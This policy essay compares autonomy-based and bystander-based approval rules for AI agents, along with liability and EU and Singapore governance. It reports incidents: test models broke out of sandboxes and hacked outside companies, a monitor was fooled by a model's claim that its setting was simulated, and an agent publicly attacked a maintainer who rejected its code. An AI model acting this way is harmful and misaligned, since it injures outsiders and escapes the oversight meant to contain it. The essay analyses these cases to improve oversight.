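Meta also blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta's model exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

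The victims were all outsiders, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Yet the bystander rule would probably have required little oversight of these tests, because the targets were supposed to be fictional. In the earlier formula, the number of bystanders exposed by each error (k) would have been set at zero, making the expected harm zero however badly a model behaved. Anthropic acknowledged that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

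A bystander rule can cover such cases if the risk estimate includes the chance that testers are wrong about the setting. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a year. Each has a one-in-1,000 chance of an open internet connection, and one in 100 of the open tests ends in a break-in. The company should expect an average of one break-in a year (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01). It might see none for years and then several in a week, since one configuration error can open thousands of tests at once.

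The autonomy rule would have done better here. In each of Anthropic's runs, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no human turns between its actions, so the runs would have scored near the top of most autonomy scales. But a supervisor who believed the test was sealed could have approved every step as part of the exercise. One type of automatic monitor failed in a similar way when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 record, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated.

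Checking the network first would have been less work than supervising every run, and probably more reliable. Feng and colleagues allow an exception for fully autonomous agents in a closed environment, but somebody has to verify that the environment is closed. A sealed network also isn't always possible. In a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Tests like that need a list of permitted targets and a person or system that can block the rest.

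### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared.

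An estimate of the risk to bystanders from a coding agent would probably have considered people who use the code, but it might have missed the risk to a maintainer's reputation. Without listing possible victims, an inspector could have seen beforehand that the agent could publish text about strangers and that nobody had to read it first. Requiring approval would at least have shown the operator the post, but an operator who agreed with the post's complaint could have approved it, and Shambaugh would have had no say.

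### How the AI Act would classify an agent

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from Interface, says it is unclear how the Act classifies them and that the rules for general-purpose models will probably cover them at least in part. The rules on systemic risk would probably apply to the underlying model if it is powerful enough, and the agent built on it would get its own risk tier.

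An agent sold only for writing code and arranging meetings would normally fall outside the high-risk tier. The transparency rules could still require it to tell people it writes to that it is an AI, but Article 14 on human oversight would not apply. Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, covers only high-risk uses, so it wouldn't have helped Shambaugh. As with the spreadsheet assistant, advertising the agent for every kind of work without ruling out hiring would probably make it high-risk. Nearly identical agents could therefore be subject to very different rules because of how their sellers describe them.

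The European Commission has relied on the rules for models in responding to the break-ins. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

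Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. The Commission could respond that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the lawyers are right, outsiders would have the least protection when models run without their usual safeguards. An exemption for research makes more sense if it ends once a test reaches somebody else's computer.

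### Certificates, liability and approval

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. A government agency, non-profit or company would then test the agent privately. If a later change invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to repeat the process, though minor updates could go through faster.

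The certificate might help outsiders, because other developers and agents could read it. An email provider, for example, could refuse messages from agents certified to act without approval. But a level 4 agent, whose user only approves actions, has to recognise which ones are consequential enough to ask about, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard. If the Matplotlib agent had been at level 4, its operator would have seen the post only if the agent had treated publishing it as consequential.

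Interface would use an agent's level of autonomy to decide who is liable for the harm it causes. The proposal draws on British law for self-driving cars, which moves liability away from the person in the car when the car drives itself. Users of agents at levels 1 to 3 would carry most of the liability, which would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5. At level 5, developers might face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Interface also suggests insurance under which insurers would compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

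An agent's autonomy level is more useful for assigning liability than for measuring danger, because it gives some indication of who could have prevented the harm. But users who expect the developer to pay may deploy agents carelessly, so Interface wants them to remain partly liable. Developers could also add approval requests that they expect people to click through, and then blame the user. A court would have to ask whether the approval gave the user a real chance to prevent the harm. Interface acknowledges that there was little evidence on how well the British system works, since self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

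An outsider harmed by an AI agent shouldn't have to wait for compensation while the user and developer argue over the agent's level of autonomy. A rule of liability to third parties could separate compensating the outsider from dividing the loss between the user and developer. If an agent caused an outsider to lose $90,000, an insurer would pay the full amount at once. It might then recover $60,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the user, depending on how much control each had. The outsider would get the same compensation however autonomous the agent was.

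But liability would have done little for Shambaugh, because the operator was anonymous and a damaged reputation is harder to price than a damaged car. Interface adds that people may not know they are dealing with an agent at all. Requiring agents to carry a traceable identity would help, and is one of the ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues).

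The Consensus would match oversight to each action's risk and reversibility, and it cites Singapore's own governance framework. Under that framework, organisations should require human approval in four kinds of case: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The first two triggers depend on what an action could do. The third could catch a coding agent that suddenly starts writing about a person, even if nobody had foreseen that harm.

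These triggers apply to individual actions, which suits agents better than setting one level of oversight for the whole system. If an agent passes work to other agents, the Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for oversight along the whole chain. Otherwise, an agent that needed approval to send email could hand the message to one that didn't. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers' warning that attackers may exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

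Singapore's four triggers don't mention outsiders, and the user sets the boundaries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could satisfy all ten principles and still pose risks to "people uninvolved in an agent's operation", and call for more research on this.

### Organising a conference

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a conference. The agent searches the web for venues and speakers, edits a shared planning file, emails strangers, pays suppliers and posts publicly. The user writes the invitation, chooses who receives it, and sets the amount and recipient of each payment. The agent decides everything else, including how to answer people who write back.

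An autonomy rule would require approval of each action the agent decides on by itself. A bystander rule would require approval of each action that could directly harm someone outside the organising team. A combined rule could use the risk to outsiders to determine whether anyone has to check an action, and the agent's autonomy to determine how. The organiser would then approve messages one at a time if the agent wrote them, but could approve them as a batch if the organiser had written the text.

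The table shows how many approvals each rule would require, using invented numbers.

| Step | Actions | Who decides the content | Autonomy rule | Bystander rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 200 | Agent | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to the planning file | 40 | Agent | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invitations to strangers | 250 | Organiser | 0 | 250 | 1 |
| Replies to strangers | 50 | Agent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
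| Payments | 12 | Organiser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public posts | 8 | Agent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **560** | | **298** | **308** | **59** |

At a minute each, the approvals would take about five hours under either single rule and one hour under the combined rule. The combined rule takes less time than the bystander rule only because one approval covers all 250 invitations. A bystander rule could also allow batches, but that would require a reason to treat invitations differently from replies. The obvious reason is that a person has already decided what the invitations say, which concerns the agent's autonomy.

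The number of approvals matters less than the problems they might catch. The next table lists six things that could go wrong and shows whether each rule would make the organiser review the action involved.

| Possible harm | Autonomy rule | Bystander rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit deletes a guest's nut allergy from the list the caterer will use | Checked | Missed | Missed |
| The invitation shows each recipient everyone else's email address | Missed | Checked | Checked |
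| A reply falsely says that a speaker withdrew because of misconduct | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A post announces a speaker who hasn't agreed to come | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A payment goes to a fraudster because the organiser copied a fake invoice | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Thousands of agents send researchers more invitations than they can read | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each rule misses three of the six harms. The combined rule misses the same harms as the bystander rule but needs only about a fifth as many approvals. It may also catch more harms in practice, because an organiser who has to approve 250 identical invitations will probably be less careful by the time the false reply appears.

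The missing allergy could cause the worst injury in the table, but the bystander rule misses it because editing a file looks harmless. The rule should classify an edit by where the file goes next. One extra approval before the list reaches the caterer would bring the combined total to 60, though the organiser would need the guests' original forms to notice the omission.

The fake invoice needs a different safeguard, since an organiser who believes it would probably approve the payment. A bank would have a better chance of stopping the payment if it checked whether the account belongs to the named supplier, and a spending limit would at least cap the loss.

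Singapore's trigger for irreversible actions would cover the payments as well as the emails and posts. Read literally, it would require 320 approvals, more than any of the three rules would, although the Consensus also allows batch review. Those 320 actions make up 57% of the agent's actions, compared with 0.8% in Anthropic's sample. The figures for the conference agent are invented, but an agent that deals mostly with people will take far more irreversible actions than one that mostly edits code.

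The flood of invitations is the hardest problem because no single organiser causes it. If 10,000 conferences used such agents, they would send 2.5 million invitations, which would take about 21,000 hours to read at 30 seconds each. If they all went to the same 50,000 researchers, each would receive 50. An organiser approving one polite invitation would correctly see nothing wrong with it. The agents' searches could also add up. If all 10,000 agents consulted the same volunteer-run list of venues 200 times each, the site would get two million requests.

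Liability wouldn't help much either, because nobody sues over losing 30 seconds. Someone who can see the total number of messages a person receives from agents has to set a limit. An agent's developer could cap how many of its customers' agents write to the same stranger in a week, but it can't count messages from other developers' agents. The recipient's email provider can count them all if agents identify themselves, and it could hold back the excess without asking organisers to approve anything.
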